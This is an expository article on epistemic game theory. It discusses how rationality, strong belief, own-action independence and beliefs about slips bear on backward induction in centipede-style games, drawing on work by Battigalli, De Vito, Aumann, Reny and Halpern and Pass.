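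Battigalli and colleagues prove that this holds for all games of perfect information with at most two moves in a row and no relevant ties. If the players are materially rational and initially certain of each other's material rationality, they follow a Nash equilibrium path. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium path is possible, even if the players are also certain of each other's certainty, and so on without end. The proof uses the same argument as the case with 0.01. The first mover must have correct expectations about the reply to any move she plans with positive probability. She can be wrong about the replies to her other moves, so she may pass over a better one, but she cannot do worse than she would in some equilibrium.

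### How the centipede reaches the third move

With three moves, play may not even follow a Nash equilibrium path. In the three-move centipede, the only such path is for Ann to stop at once. Battigalli and colleagues describe a state in which Ann continues, Bob continues and Ann then stops, for payoffs of 3 and 1. Both players are materially rational in this state, and there is common belief in this at the start. The example needs three types of Ann and two of Bob, which are given informal names below.

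| Type | Expects at the start | Expects if Ann continues | Takes the other player to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual Ann | both continue, then Ann stops | the same | actual Bob |
| Actual Bob | Ann stops at once | both continue to the end | textbook Ann, but reckless Ann if she continues |
| Textbook Ann | Ann stops at once | Bob stops | textbook Bob |
| Textbook Bob | Ann stops at once | Bob stops | textbook Ann |
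| Reckless Ann | both continue to the end | the same | actual Bob |

The actual Bob reasons as in the example for Ben-Porath's theorem, taking Ann's "continue" as a sign that she will continue again. He and the actual Ann each have a plan that is optimal given their own expectations, and each follows it.

Common belief in material rationality holds because Bob's mistake is about which Ann he faces. He is initially certain that she is the textbook Ann, who stops at once and is materially rational. The textbook Ann is certain that she faces the textbook Bob in a game where everybody expects backward induction, so she also believes that there is common belief in material rationality. The actual Ann knows which Bob she faces and what he believes, so she has no false belief at any level. Only the reckless Ann fails to plan optimally, since she intends to take 2 at the third move when she could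 have 3. Nobody assigns her any probability until Bob is surprised.

Ann predicts her own behaviour perfectly at every point, so a lack of self-knowledge does not explain why backward induction fails here. She profits from Bob's wrong guess about her last move.

The result changes if belief becomes knowledge, which cannot be false. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, proved that Ann stops at once if it is common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally at the points they reach (material rationality). He considers the last move that play could reach under this assumption. Suppose it were the third. Bob would then know at his turn that Ann was going to stop after him, leaving him with 1, so he would stop first and take 2. Play therefore cannot get past the second move. But then Ann knows that Bob will stop there and leave her with 0, so she stops at the start and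 takes 1. The proof assumes nothing about what players would do at moves that play cannot reach. Aumann warns that common knowledge of material rationality does not give backward induction in every game.

Even in the centipede game, whether a choice is rational can depend on when it is judged. In Aumann's example, Bob cannot tell at the start whether Ann will continue and then stop, or will stop at once but would continue at the third move if play reached it. Bob should stop at his turn in the first case. In the second, continuing would be better, although his turn never comes. He can therefore plan to continue without being irrational, given what he knows at the start, and play may reach the third move. But continuing is a mistake given what he knows when his turn comes, because Ann has ruled out the second case by not stopping at once.

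### What brings backward induction back

In the two-firm game, Ann only has to keep believing that Bob is materially rational when she considers going up. Strong belief requires this because "up" does not contradict his material rationality. She must then expect him to reply "left", so "up" is worth 3 to her and she chooses it. Battigalli and colleagues prove this for all games with two moves in a row and no relevant ties, provided the model includes types like the textbook Ann and Bob, who expect backward induction at every point.

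Strong belief works in the centipede too. A materially rational Ann might continue at the first move because she hopes to stop at the third. Bob must therefore keep believing that she is materially rational and expect her to stop next, so he takes 2 at his turn. The Bob in the table violates strong belief when he switches to believing that he faces the reckless Ann. If Ann strongly believes that Bob is materially rational and that he reasons this way, she stops at once.

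In longer games the players need common strong belief in material rationality, which extends the chain of strong beliefs indefinitely, as in strong rationalizability. Battigalli and colleagues show that play then follows the backward-induction path in every game of perfect information without relevant ties, if the set of types is complete. A complete set has a type for every possible system of beliefs. With fewer types, they can guarantee only that play follows a Nash equilibrium path, since the model may lack a type that could explain a surprising move.

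The model does not specify what players would do at points that play never reaches, so none of this requires them to predict that behaviour correctly. Ann has to plan sensibly for those points and follow her plan on the path of play. Beyond that, the result depends on how she and Bob interpret each other after a surprise.

### What the usual models take for granted

In the usual model of the two-firm game, initial belief in Bob's rationality was enough. Bob has a strategy there, "left after up, right after down", and when Ann is certain that he is rational, she is certain of all of it. Choosing "up" gives her no information about his strategy, so she still expects "left" when she considers that move. Battigalli and colleagues translate models with strategies into path-only models and find that four properties always come along:

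- Each player's plan is definite, with one move for every point.
- For every point of the game, there is some state in which play gets there and everybody has followed their plans.
- Each player strongly believes that the others follow their plans.
- Each player's beliefs about the other players' types do not change merely because of the player's own move.

They call the last property *own-action independence*. If E is any statement about how the other players think, then

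β(E | h) = β(E | h, a)

for every point h at which the player moves and every action a available there. Bob may still do different things after "up" and after "down", because he sees which one Ann chose. The condition only says that Ann cannot change her view of Bob's beliefs and plans by moving.

These properties rule out both forms of Ann's fear. If she strongly believes that Bob follows his plans, she cannot expect him to plan "left" and then go right. Under own-action independence, she cannot think that going up would reveal that Bob has a worse plan. When both properties hold, Ann goes up if she is materially rational and initially certain that Bob plans optimally. Battigalli and De Vito likewise conclude that a standard framework for strong rationalizability implicitly assumes that players follow their plans and have common full belief in this.

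In the centipede, by contrast, Battigalli and colleagues report that the properties still do not exclude any path that Ben-Porath's assumptions allow, including the one that ends with Ann's second turn. Own-action independence does not rule out Bob's mistake, because he changes his mind about Ann after seeing *her* move. So the usual model yields backward induction in the two-firm game with the help of unstated assumptions about plans and beliefs, but in the centipede those assumptions are not enough, and the players also need to explain surprises charitably.

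### When independence fails between players who cannot see each other

Own-action independence is especially easy to take for granted when players move without seeing each other's choices. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, Bob can stay out and get 1, or enter a guessing game. If he enters, he and Ann each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. Bob gets 3 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Ann gets 0 in every case.

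Bob should enter according to the ordinary calculation. If he gives probability p to Ann choosing right, then left is worth 3p to him and right is worth 3(1 − p). These add up to 3, so the better one is worth at least 1.5. But suppose he thinks that if he chose left, Ann would have chosen left with probability 0.8, and that if he chose right, she would have chosen right with probability 0.8. Then left and right are each worth 0.6 to him, and he stays out. His plan is optimal by the formula for V, since he evaluates each action with the beliefs he would have after taking it.

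Bob's belief seems superstitious, because Ann does not see his choice and gains nothing from matching it. The four properties, suitably extended to games in which players don't see every move, rule it out.

### Players who can see through each other

Sometimes a player has good reason to think that switching would change what others do. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study players whose intentions may be visible to others. In their example, two large firms each decide whether to cooperate with the other or sue it. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a large penalty p.

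| Firm 1 \ Firm 2 | Cooperate | Sue |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0, 0 | −p, r |
| **Sue** | r, −p | r − p, r − p |

Each firm gains r by suing, whatever the other does, so suing is the only rationalizable choice in the ordinary sense. But each has to discuss the decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. Suppose a firm expects the other to cooperate, but thinks that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue too, imposing a penalty p. Suing is then worth r − εp, which is less than the 0 from cooperating if εp > r. If r is 1 and p is 100, a 2 per cent chance of a leak makes suing worth −1, and both firms can rationally cooperate. Halpern and Pass suggest that the same may happen between individuals, whose visible guilt or wider pupils might reveal their intentions.

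The formal comparison is between a player's payoff from her intended strategy, given her current beliefs, and her payoff from each alternative, given what she believes would be the case if she switched to it. As *Translucent Players* (2016) points out, the ordinary definition of a best reply is the special case in which her beliefs about the other players are the same whether or not she switches.

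The predictions become much weaker if players may believe anything about the effects of switching. Halpern and Pass show that reasoning about each other's rationality then eliminates a strategy only if some alternative's worst result is better than the strategy's best result. They call the eliminated strategy minimax dominated. In the lawsuit game this eliminates nothing as long as the penalty exceeds the reward, because the best result of cooperating (0) is then above the worst result of suing (r − p).

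It can still remove a lot in other games. In one of the paper's examples, two players each announce a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and a player who announced the larger one receives an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 earns at most 1, and any higher number earns at least 1.5, so nobody announces 1. With 1 ruled out, announcing 2 earns at most 2 and any higher number earns at least 2.5, so nobody announces 2 either. The same reasoning removes each number in turn until only k is left.

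Halpern and Pass also prove that ordinary rationalizability holds again if a switch by one player leaves the others' strategies and beliefs unchanged. It is enough that the player's beliefs about the others would be the same whether or not she switched, even if her switch would in fact change their strategies or beliefs.

Their results for players who know each other's actual strategies resemble those for the two firms choosing output. If there is only common belief in rationality, any combination of strategies is possible as long as each player gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself against the worst the others could do. Fear of punishments that no rational opponent would inflict may stop players from switching strategies, just as Ann stays down for fear of a reply that would hurt Bob. Such fears disappear if each player believes that the others would still be rational if she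 switched, and that they would still believe the same of their opponents. In both models, being certain that the others are rational only on the course of play one expects is not enough to rule out these fears.

### Is it reasonable to drop independence?

Game theorists rely on independence well beyond sequential games. *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (2017) places it at the core of Nash equilibrium, where players choose separately and each holds the opponent's strategy fixed. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) identifies it as an unstated assumption in a well-known 1987 argument by Aumann, and calls it strategic independence. We should not expect the familiar results to hold without independence, so dropping it needs a justification.

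A leak is a straightforward justification, because the switch then causes the other player to act differently. Halpern and Pass considered making the leak part of the game, with its own moves and probabilities. They would have had to specify how likely each leak was, how players respond to leaks and to leaks about those responses, and what it means to "intend" an action that one may still revise. These responses and further leaks could continue without limit, so even a small game would need infinitely long strategies. Their model is simpler, though the conclusion still depends on how likely a leak is. With a penalty of 100 and a reward of 1, a leak probability above 1 per cent is enough for the firms to cooperate, but with a penalty of 2 it would have to be above 50 per cent.

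Another justification is similarity. If two people reason in the same way, each can treat her own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, although she has no influence on it. In the model in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), agents take their actions to be dependent because their decision procedures are alike. In the lawsuit game with a penalty of 100 and a reward of 1, a firm that reasons this way prefers to cooperate if it thinks the probability that the two decisions match is above 0.505. Decision theorists have long disputed whether it should reason this way. Critics reply that the firm's choice doesn't affect the other firm's decision, and that suing brings 1 more whatever the other firm does. They would keep own-action independence when evaluating options even if the choices are in fact correlated.

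Neither justification gives Ann much reason to go down in the two-firm output game. Bob sees her move before he replies, so he would learn nothing new from a leak, and after "up" it is in his interest to go left however he found out. Similarity gives her a slightly better reason. Ann was certain that she would go down, so going up would show her that she does not always do what she plans. If Bob is like her, perhaps he doesn't either. But if x is the probability that he goes right after "up", going up is worth 3(1 − x) to her, which is less than the 1 she gets by going down only if x is above two thirds. She would have to conclude from a single lapse of her own that Bob would probably act against both his plan and his interest.

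## Reading an unexpected move as a mistake or as a plan

When Ann makes a move that Bob was certain she would not make, he may have been wrong about her plan, or she may have failed to follow it. If a model assumes that players always carry out their plans, Bob has to conclude that he was wrong about hers. The path-only model lets him suspect that Ann did not follow her plan, but it contains no facts about unreached moves, so a plan for such a move is neither right nor wrong. Battigalli and De Vito include those facts and still treat the plan as a belief. They can therefore describe a player who is wrong about what she would do, and an opponent who has to guess whether she will depart from her plan again.

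### When plan and behaviour agree

In their framework, a state of the world specifies each player's type, as before, but it now specifies a move at every point of the game instead of only a path. These moves are the players' behaviour, so what Ann would do at the third turn is a fact about her even if play never gets there. Her plan is still part of her type.

Ann is *consistent* if, at every point where it would be her turn, her plan gives probability one to the move she would make. If she plans "stop then stop" in the three-move centipede but would continue at the third move, she is inconsistent. Nobody observes this, because she stops at the first move. She is *consistent from a given point on* if her plan and behaviour agree at that point and at every later one. If she plans "stop then stop" but her behaviour is "continue then stop", she is inconsistent at the start and consistent from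 Bob's turn on.

Bob *believes in continuation consistency* if he is certain, at every point of the game, that the other players are consistent from that point on. If Ann continues, contrary to what he thought was her plan, he still expects her to follow that plan at her next turn. The condition concerns only his beliefs about the other players, so he can satisfy it even if those beliefs are wrong or he doesn't follow his own plan.

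Optimal planning is defined as in the path-only model, except that Battigalli and De Vito add own-action independence. Without independence, a player may foresee a change of mind that she would like to prevent. In the concert game with an outside option worth 2, suppose Ann at first gives probability 0.8 to Bob choosing C, but would give it only 0.2 once inside. At the start, she expects 2.4 from "enter, then C". But she knows that once inside she would prefer M (0.8 against 0.6), so she stays out and wishes she could commit to C. Independence excludes this case, because it requires that her own entry not change her belief about Bob.

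A player is *rational* in this framework if she plans optimally and is consistent. This requirement is stricter than material rationality because the plan has to match her behaviour even at points that play never reaches.

### Backward induction without accurate self-knowledge

Battigalli and De Vito adapt Reny's four-move game. The table gives their payoffs for Ann. Bob's payoffs are the same as in the earlier version because only their order matters.

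| Move | Player | Payoffs after "stop" (Ann, Bob) | After "continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann | 2, 0 | Bob moves |
| Second | Bob | 0, 2 | Ann moves again |
| Third | Ann | 1, 1 | Bob moves again |
| Fourth | Bob | 0, 3 | the game ends with 3, 0 |

By backward induction, both players stop at every turn. Battigalli and De Vito consider any game of perfect information without relevant ties in which the players plan optimally and believe in continuation consistency, and there is common full belief in both. They prove that every player then has the backward-induction plan, and that there is common full belief in this as well.

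The proof works back from the last move. Bob plans to stop at the fourth move, because 3 is more than 0 and he has nobody left to predict. At the third move, Ann is certain that Bob plans optimally, and therefore that he plans to stop. Belief in continuation consistency makes her certain that he will follow this plan, so she plans to take 1 rather than 0. At the second move, Bob is certain that Ann has this plan and will follow it from now on, although she has just departed from it, so he plans to take 2 rather than 1. Ann foresees this at the first move and plans to take 2 rather than 0. Each step backwards uses one more layer of beliefs about beliefs, so this game needs only three layers.

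The proof never assumes that a player is right about her own behaviour. Ann must believe that Bob will follow his plan, and Bob must believe that Ann will follow hers, but neither has to follow it. Battigalli and De Vito's construction, applied to the four-move game, gives a model with one type per player. The theorem's assumptions hold at every state of this model, and the states include every possible combination of behaviour, so the assumptions do not restrict what the players actually do in this game. Ann can have the backward-induction plan and be certain that she will stop, yet continue at both of her turns.

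If the players are also consistent, they carry out their plans and would stop at every turn. A weaker condition is enough to determine the path of play, namely that they follow their plans at the points they reach. Suppose Ann would in fact continue at the third move. She and Bob are both wrong about what she would do there, but she still stops at her first move and gets 2. If she is instead wrong about her first move, she continues, Bob stops as planned, and she gets nothing.

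### A slip or an over-optimistic plan

Suppose Bob was certain that Ann would stop at once, but she continues. He may keep his view of how she thinks and conclude that she planned to stop at both her turns, slipped at the first, and will stop at the third move as planned. Continuing would then bring him 1, so he stops and takes 2.

He may instead decide that he misjudged her. Battigalli and De Vito include a type of Ann, called a "simpleton", who expects Bob to continue at both of his turns. For her, it is optimal to continue twice and collect 3. If Bob takes Ann's move as part of this plan, he continues and then stops at the fourth move for 3, as he does under strong rationalizability.

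Either way, Bob still believes that Ann plans optimally and will follow her plan from now on. If he thinks she slipped, he stops believing that she has followed her plan so far. If he thinks she is over-optimistic, he stops believing that she expects him to choose sensibly at the fourth move. The backward-induction theorem rules out over-optimism because it requires common full belief. After any move, Bob must remain certain that Ann considers him an optimal planner who will follow his plan, and an over-optimistic Ann doesn't believe this about him.

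Ann stops at the first move no matter how she expects Bob to explain her entry. If he would take it as a slip and stop, she would get 0 by entering. If he would take it as over-optimism and continue, she could get at most 1, by stopping at the third move. Both are less than the 2 she gets by stopping at the first move, so the path is the same in either case, and Bob's explanation can't be inferred from it. In the three-move centipede, by contrast, his explanation can change the path.

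*Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010) describes the two patterns of thought more generally. A player who reasons backwards draws no conclusions from past choices, while one who reasons forwards looks for a plausible reason behind them. In the paper's example, the first player can end the game with a payoff of 3 or go on to a stage where she and an opponent choose simultaneously. She can get more than 3 only if the opponent picks an option that is never in his interest. If she goes on, an opponent who reasons forwards concludes that she is hoping for this option and changes his own choice in response. An opponent who reasons backwards need not explain why she went on. In Battigalli and De Vito's framework, he explicitly attributes her move to a departure from her plan.

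### Simultaneous moves and strong belief

A second theorem extends the backward-induction result to games with simultaneous moves in which everyone sees each round of moves before the next begins. Battigalli and De Vito prove that if players are consistent, and the assumptions about optimal planning and continuation consistency hold as before, the players' behaviour is backwards rationalizable. If the model's set of types is complete, every backwards rationalizable strategy is possible.

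The proof matches each round of elimination to a layer of belief. Each added layer makes a player certain, at every point in the game, that the others will continue as some strategy from the previous round prescribes, and the procedure imposes the same restriction. For the converse, Battigalli and De Vito take a surviving strategy and construct a type that plans it. After an unexpected move, this type believes that the opponent has a surviving plan that agrees with the opponent's behaviour only from that point on, so it treats the move as a mistake and expects no more mistakes.

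A companion result for initial rationalizability shows why the last part matters. It keeps common full belief in optimal planning, but players need to be certain of each other's consistency only at the start of the game. In the four-move game, once Ann enters, Bob can then believe that she still plans to stop but will continue again anyway, so he may continue himself. The backwards version rules this out because Bob must believe, after every departure from her plan, that Ann will follow it from then on.

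Battigalli and Siniscalchi showed that rationality and common strong belief in rationality lead to exactly the strongly rationalizable behaviour, and the third theorem extends their result to this framework. Since rationality here includes consistency, Bob must treat Ann's moves as deliberate as long as some optimal plan could explain them. If none could, he may conclude either that she planned badly or that she slipped.

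Battigalli and De Vito's fourth theorem removes that last choice by assuming that everybody is consistent and that there is common full belief in this. Bob therefore never considers a slip and always attributes an unexpected move to a bad plan. The possible behaviour is still exactly the strongly rationalizable behaviour. The proof again matches layers of belief with rounds of elimination, and uses completeness to find a type for each surviving strategy.

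Battigalli and De Vito then prove the theorem that allows for slips by comparison. They take a player who satisfies its weaker assumptions and keep her plan and her expectations about the others' moves. They change only her beliefs about what the others think, so that she never suspects a slip. Her behaviour stays the same, so the weaker assumptions allow no additional strategies.

Both theorems about strong belief require a complete model, which always includes a type of Ann whose over-optimism could explain the entry. The backward-induction theorem holds in any model, because Bob can always attribute an unexpected move to a mistake.

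### How likely is a second slip?

The idea that slips do not recur comes from Reinhard Selten's 1975 trembling-hand model, in which players occasionally make a move by accident. If each turn has its own small chance of an accident, independent of the others, one accident is no evidence that another will follow. As Battigalli told Bocconi University, an observer "can consider it a one-off deviation from her plan". But a player who believes in continuation consistency has to treat every deviation as a one-off. Battigalli and De Vito remark that such a player may "stubbornly neglect the past". In their example, the Bob who explains the entry as a slip keeps the same view of Ann even if she continues again at the third move.

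Bob should stop at the second move if he thinks the probability q that Ann will continue again is below one half. Stopping is worth 2 to him, and continuing is worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × 3 = 1 + 2q, which is less than 2 for any such q.

How quickly q rises depends on how slips are spread across players. Suppose that 1 per cent of players are careless and slip half the time, while the rest slip at 1 per cent of their turns. In the three-move game, Bob should continue if q is above one third. After one slip, the probability that Ann is careless is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34 per cent, and q, the probability that she slips at her next turn, is about 17 per cent, so Bob should still stop. In a longer centipede with the same trade-off, a second slip would raise the probability that she is careless to 96 per cent and q to about 48 per cent, so Bob should then continue.

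Bob's best move also depends on how many players enter deliberately. If nobody is careless and everybody slips at 1 per cent of their turns, but 2 per cent of players are over-optimistic and plan to continue twice, about two thirds of those who enter do so on purpose, so Bob should continue. If only 0.5 per cent are over-optimistic, about one third of entries are deliberate, and he should stop. The theory's two explanations correspond to extreme cases, in which Bob thinks slips are either vastly more common or vastly less common than over-optimism.

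In the four-move game, a slip seems the more natural explanation for Ann's entry. To enter on purpose, she must think it at least two-thirds likely that Bob will continue at both his turns, including the fourth move, where he would give up 3 and get nothing. But in the concert game, Ann has an ordinary reason to enter if she expects Bob to choose C. Bob would need specific evidence, such as a confusing set of buttons, to think a slip more likely.

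Players who see a mistake can sometimes expect no more mistakes without having to trust the person who made it. Battigalli and De Vito describe a game in which a fourth player, Indi, secretly decides whether Ann or Cora moves first. Ann and Cora each have a dominant action, which is best for her whatever the others do. Bob gets a turn only if the first of them to move doesn't take her dominant action, and he doesn't learn which of them it was. If he passes the move on, it goes to the other woman. Bob therefore knows that one of them made a mistake, but the next to move is always the one who didn't.

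### The dispute over Aumann's argument

Critics began to attack backward induction in the late 1980s. According to *Backward induction in games* (2000), they claimed that its defence required implausible or even incoherent assumptions. Robert Aumann responded in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) with a proof that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information. The proof uses a demanding condition called substantive rationality. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) explains that this condition requires the player to be rational at every point of the game if she were to reach it. Aumann's later proof for the centipede game needed rationality only at the points that players reach.

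Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after someone had left the path. The four-move game supports him, since Bob would be right to continue if he thought Ann was over-optimistic, and his own rationality does not determine how he should explain her entry. This does not affect Aumann's conclusion in the four-move game, because that conclusion concerns only the path and Ann stops in either case. It does matter in the three-move centipede, where the possibility that Bob will continue gives Ann a reason not to stop.

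Robert Stalnaker went further and proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply the backward-induction solution. Halpern traces the conflict to Aumann's and Stalnaker's different interpretations of the phrase "if the player were to reach" a point, and presents a single model in which both results hold under suitable assumptions. In the four-move game, the two interpretations differ over which beliefs Bob would use at the second move. Battigalli and De Vito note that Aumann's framework does not let players revise their beliefs about each other's behaviour when they reason about hypothetical situations. Bob therefore judges the second move by what he knows now, that Ann would stop at the third. If he could revise his beliefs about her after imagining that she has entered, he might expect her to continue.

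Both proofs can be correct, and the choice between them depends on whether Bob should learn anything from Ann's entry. Aumann's framework has an answer built in. Belief in continuation consistency has a similar effect, but it is an explicit assumption that one can reject. *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), whose author had long argued against Aumann, also reaches a partial reconciliation, concluding that Aumann's claim can be justified if one reinterprets "knowledge".

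Philip Reny objects that players could not keep the required beliefs throughout the game. In *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (1992), he asks whether a book that tells everybody how to play rationally could ever recommend anything but backward induction. In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), he argues that rationality cannot be common belief throughout every play of a game. The four-move game shows why. If Bob still believes that Ann is rational after she enters, he must think that she expects him to continue at the fourth move, which he would not do if he were rational. So he can consider her rational only if he supposes that she doubts his rationality.

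Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, defends strong rationalizability against the same charge, that it is contradictory to assume rationality is common knowledge at points that rational players would never reach. Battigalli answers that the theory does not assume this. Players have a common belief at the start that everybody follows the best-rationalization principle, but the theory need not remain common knowledge after every move.

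Battigalli concedes more to a related worry, that a player might pretend to be irrational. In his example, the first player can take a safe option or choose L or R, and the second player then replies without seeing which of the two she chose. R is always worse for her than the safe option, so if she passes up the safe option, the second player should infer that she chose L. His best reply to L leaves her worse off than the safe option would. But she might still choose L in the hope that he will think she is irrational and chose R, because his reply would then give her the highest payoff in the game. The theory rules this out by assuming that he keeps believing she avoids dominated choices, and that she knows he would. Battigalli admits that such manipulation is an important problem and that most theories of sequential games ignore it.

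Battigalli and De Vito's theorem answers Reny's charge of incoherence in a different way. A move can refute Ann's rationality because rationality includes following her plan, but the theorem requires full belief only in how she thinks. Players can therefore share the required beliefs at every point, even after an entry that they all consider a mistake. However, the theorem assumes that no move ever changes what players believe about each other's plans. This assumption is mild in a four-move game, but at his fiftieth turn in a hundred-move centipede, Bob would have to regard Ann's fifty decisions to continue as unrelated slips.

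## Players who cannot foresee how they would change their minds

The theorems about plans and slips assume that Ann has a plan for every one of her turns, even if she would not follow it. To make this plan, she must know what she would believe at each turn, including turns she is certain will never come. People often don't know this. Someone who is sure that a colleague will accept an offer may have no idea what she would think of him if he refused. In that case she has no forecast of her own behaviour, rather than a wrong one.

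In their paper on belief change, Battigalli and colleagues ask whether this kind of ignorance affects rationalizability. A player has *full introspection* if she knows in advance what she would believe at each of her information sets. A player with *partial introspection* knows her current beliefs and what they imply for the points she now considers possible, but not how she would react to a surprise.

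### Planning only for what seems possible

In the main example, Ann and Bob always receive equal payoffs. Ann goes north or south, and at the same time Bob quits or continues. Quitting ends the game. If Bob continues, Ann sees this and either stops or goes on. If she goes on, Bob chooses left or right without knowing whether she went north or south.

| Ann's first move | Bob quits | Bob continues, Ann stops | Ann goes on, Bob chooses left | Ann goes on, Bob chooses right |
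|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| **South** | 6.1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

(The 6.1 stands for any number slightly above 6.)

Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will quit. She goes south, because that gives her 6.1 and north gives her 6. To plan her later moves, she would need to know p, the probability she would give to "left" if Bob continued. After going south, she would get an expected 8(1 − p) from going on and 4 from stopping, so she should go on if p is below 0.5. After going north, she would get an expected 5p from going on and 2 from stopping, so she should go on if p is above 0.4. But she can choose between north and south without knowing p, because she gives "continue" probability zero and the payoffs that follow it therefore don't affect her expected payoff.

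If Bob does continue, Ann forms a belief about his next move at that point and makes a new plan. If p turns out to be 0.2, for example, she goes on. In that case, an observer who knew how she reacts to surprises could have correctly described her behaviour from the start by the strategy "south, then go on", even though that strategy was never her plan.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that planning in stages leads to the same behaviour as planning everything in advance. The resulting strategies need differ only at points in the game that cannot be reached if the player follows them.

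This result requires a minimal form of the chain rule. A player whose beliefs violate it can do worse because she doesn't foresee how she will change her mind. In another of their games, Ann can take 2 at once. If she doesn't, she can take 1 or leave the matter to Bob, whose choice gives her either 4 or 0. At first she gives the 4 a probability of 0.6, so leaving it to Bob is worth 2.4 and she passes up the 2. Then her estimate drops to 0.2. Leaving it to him is now worth only 0.8, so she takes the 1. If she had foreseen this change of mind, she would have taken the 2. The chain rule excludes the change because Bob has not moved and she has learned nothing about him.

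### Two versions of the chain rule

The minimal form, forward consistency, relates Ann's beliefs at two points only if one comes after the other on the same line of play. If she thought the later point possible at the earlier one, she must update by Bayes' rule. The full chain rule also relates her beliefs at points on different lines of play, whenever what she knows about the other players at one point includes everything she knows about them at the other. She must therefore hold the same belief about Bob at any two points where she has the same information about him.

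The full rule and the forward rule differ at the histories "north, continue" and "south, continue". At each, Ann has learned only that Bob continued, and he made that choice without seeing hers. The full rule therefore requires the same p after both. The forward rule does not, because neither history comes after the other and Ann initially gave "continue" probability zero. Under the forward rule, her p can be 0.3 after north and 0.7 after south, and she would then stop in both cases. No single p would make her stop in both, since she stops after north only if p is at most 0.4 and after south only if p is at least 0.5.

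So the forward rule lets Ann's belief about Bob depend on her own past move, which violates own-action independence. Such a belief looked like superstition in the guessing game, where Bob stayed out because he thought Ann would match whatever he chose, but it is easier to excuse here. Bob compared his two beliefs and acted on the difference, whereas Ann never compares hers, because she forms a belief about Bob's next move only once he has continued. If she were fully introspective, she would notice that she was about to interpret the same evidence in two ways. Battigalli and colleagues see the full rule as a natural result of such introspection, though they say it might instead be built into the way a person forms beliefs.

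The two rules coincide if players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, so the centipede games are unaffected. In such games, Ann's own move tells her nothing new about Bob's strategy, and even the forward rule makes her keep her belief about it. (In the game of the two firms, Ann could fear that going up would change Bob's reply because the path-only model also gives probabilities to her own moves, so that she could surprise herself.)

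A still stricter rule, complete consistency, covers what Ann would believe if she learned any fact about Bob's strategy, including facts the game could never reveal to her. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will end the game, though he could choose a, b or c, and she picks two of these letters to watch. If she learns that he chose one of them, she has to guess which. Depending on the pair she picked, she might think a more likely than b, b more likely than c, and c more likely than a. The full chain rule allows this circle because she gave all three letters probability zero at the start and no pair contains another. Complete consistency forbids it because she would have no coherent belief if she learned only that Bob had chosen one of the three. Emiliano Catonini, who co-wrote the paper, has connected such inconsistencies with a willingness to accept bets that lose money on average.

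### Why the predictions stay the same

Battigalli and colleagues prove that, in each round, strong rationalizability leaves the same strategies under all three rules. In the north–south game, the first round removes Bob's "continue, then left" because it gives him at most 5, while quitting gives him at least 6. In the second round, Ann must therefore expect "right" if Bob continues. After going south she would go on and get 8, and going north is worse however likely she thinks Bob is to continue, so her only remaining strategy is "south, then go on". In the third round, Bob continues and then chooses right, and both get 8. What Ann would have believed after going north doesn't matter at any stage.

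The general proof works the same way. Any two points that one of Ann's strategies allows play to reach either lie on the same line of play, in which case the forward rule already connects her beliefs, or reveal incompatible facts about the other players, in which case no version of the rule compares her beliefs directly. Her beliefs at points the strategy rules out don't affect whether it is a best reply at the points it allows. One can therefore change those beliefs until the whole system satisfies even the strictest rule, and the paper shows how to do this without disturbing any strong belief. For example, if "south, then stop" rests on a p of 0.7 after south and 0.3 after north, one changes the 0.3 to 0.7. Every strategy that some forward-consistent beliefs can justify can therefore be justified under the stricter rules too, and repeating the argument round by round proves the theorem.

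The scope of the result depends on the version of rationalizability.

| Version | Where the choice of rule makes no difference |
|---|---|
| Strong | All finite games without chance moves in which players remember their own moves and what they have learned |
| Initial | The same games |
| Backwards | Those of the same games in which everybody sees each round of moves before the next begins |
| Strong, with added limits on players' initial beliefs | The same games as the strong version |
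| Strong, with added limits on beliefs after a surprise | Not guaranteed, even in the north–south game |

The results for the strong version extend to games in which players have private information about payoffs.

The backwards version needs a separate proof, which Battigalli and colleagues give in the extended version of their paper from August 2022. After any surprise, Ann must expect the others to move from then on as surviving strategies prescribe, and rewriting her beliefs could violate this requirement. The proof first replaces the strategies she attributes to the others with ones that make the same moves from the current point on and agree with surviving strategies on lines of play she has left behind. The proof covers only games with observable actions, which excludes the north–south game because Bob chooses between left and right without knowing where Ann went.

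This theorem relaxes the rule for beliefs, but the usual justification of the backwards version still assumes that players plan for every point in advance. The solution doesn't seem to need this. Bob has to expect Ann to choose well at any point she reaches, but she can do so without having thought about it beforehand.

The last row of the table matters because analysts often assume something about how players would react to surprises. The proof rewrites beliefs for one strategy at a time, and different strategies may need different changes, so it can fail when an assumption fixes a belief that needs rewriting. Suppose quitting pays 6 whichever way Ann went, and everybody takes two things for granted: Ann would expect "right" if she had gone north and Bob continued, and Bob is certain at the start that she will go north and then stop. Bob quits, since continuing would bring him 2, and Ann,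 who expects this, may go either way. If she goes south and he continues after all, under the full rule she must expect "right" there too, so she goes on. Under the forward rule she may expect "left" and stop. The two rules differ on what Ann would do, but only after a move that Bob does not make under either.

### Beliefs held only at the moment of choice

Battigalli and colleagues still describe what Ann would believe at every point, even if she doesn't know it herself. Bonanno leaves those beliefs out in *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* (2014), where a state specifies the moves that players actually make and the beliefs each player holds when it is their turn. A player may expect to have no further turn and then find that she has one. The model specifies her new beliefs at that turn, but no earlier belief about what she would do there.

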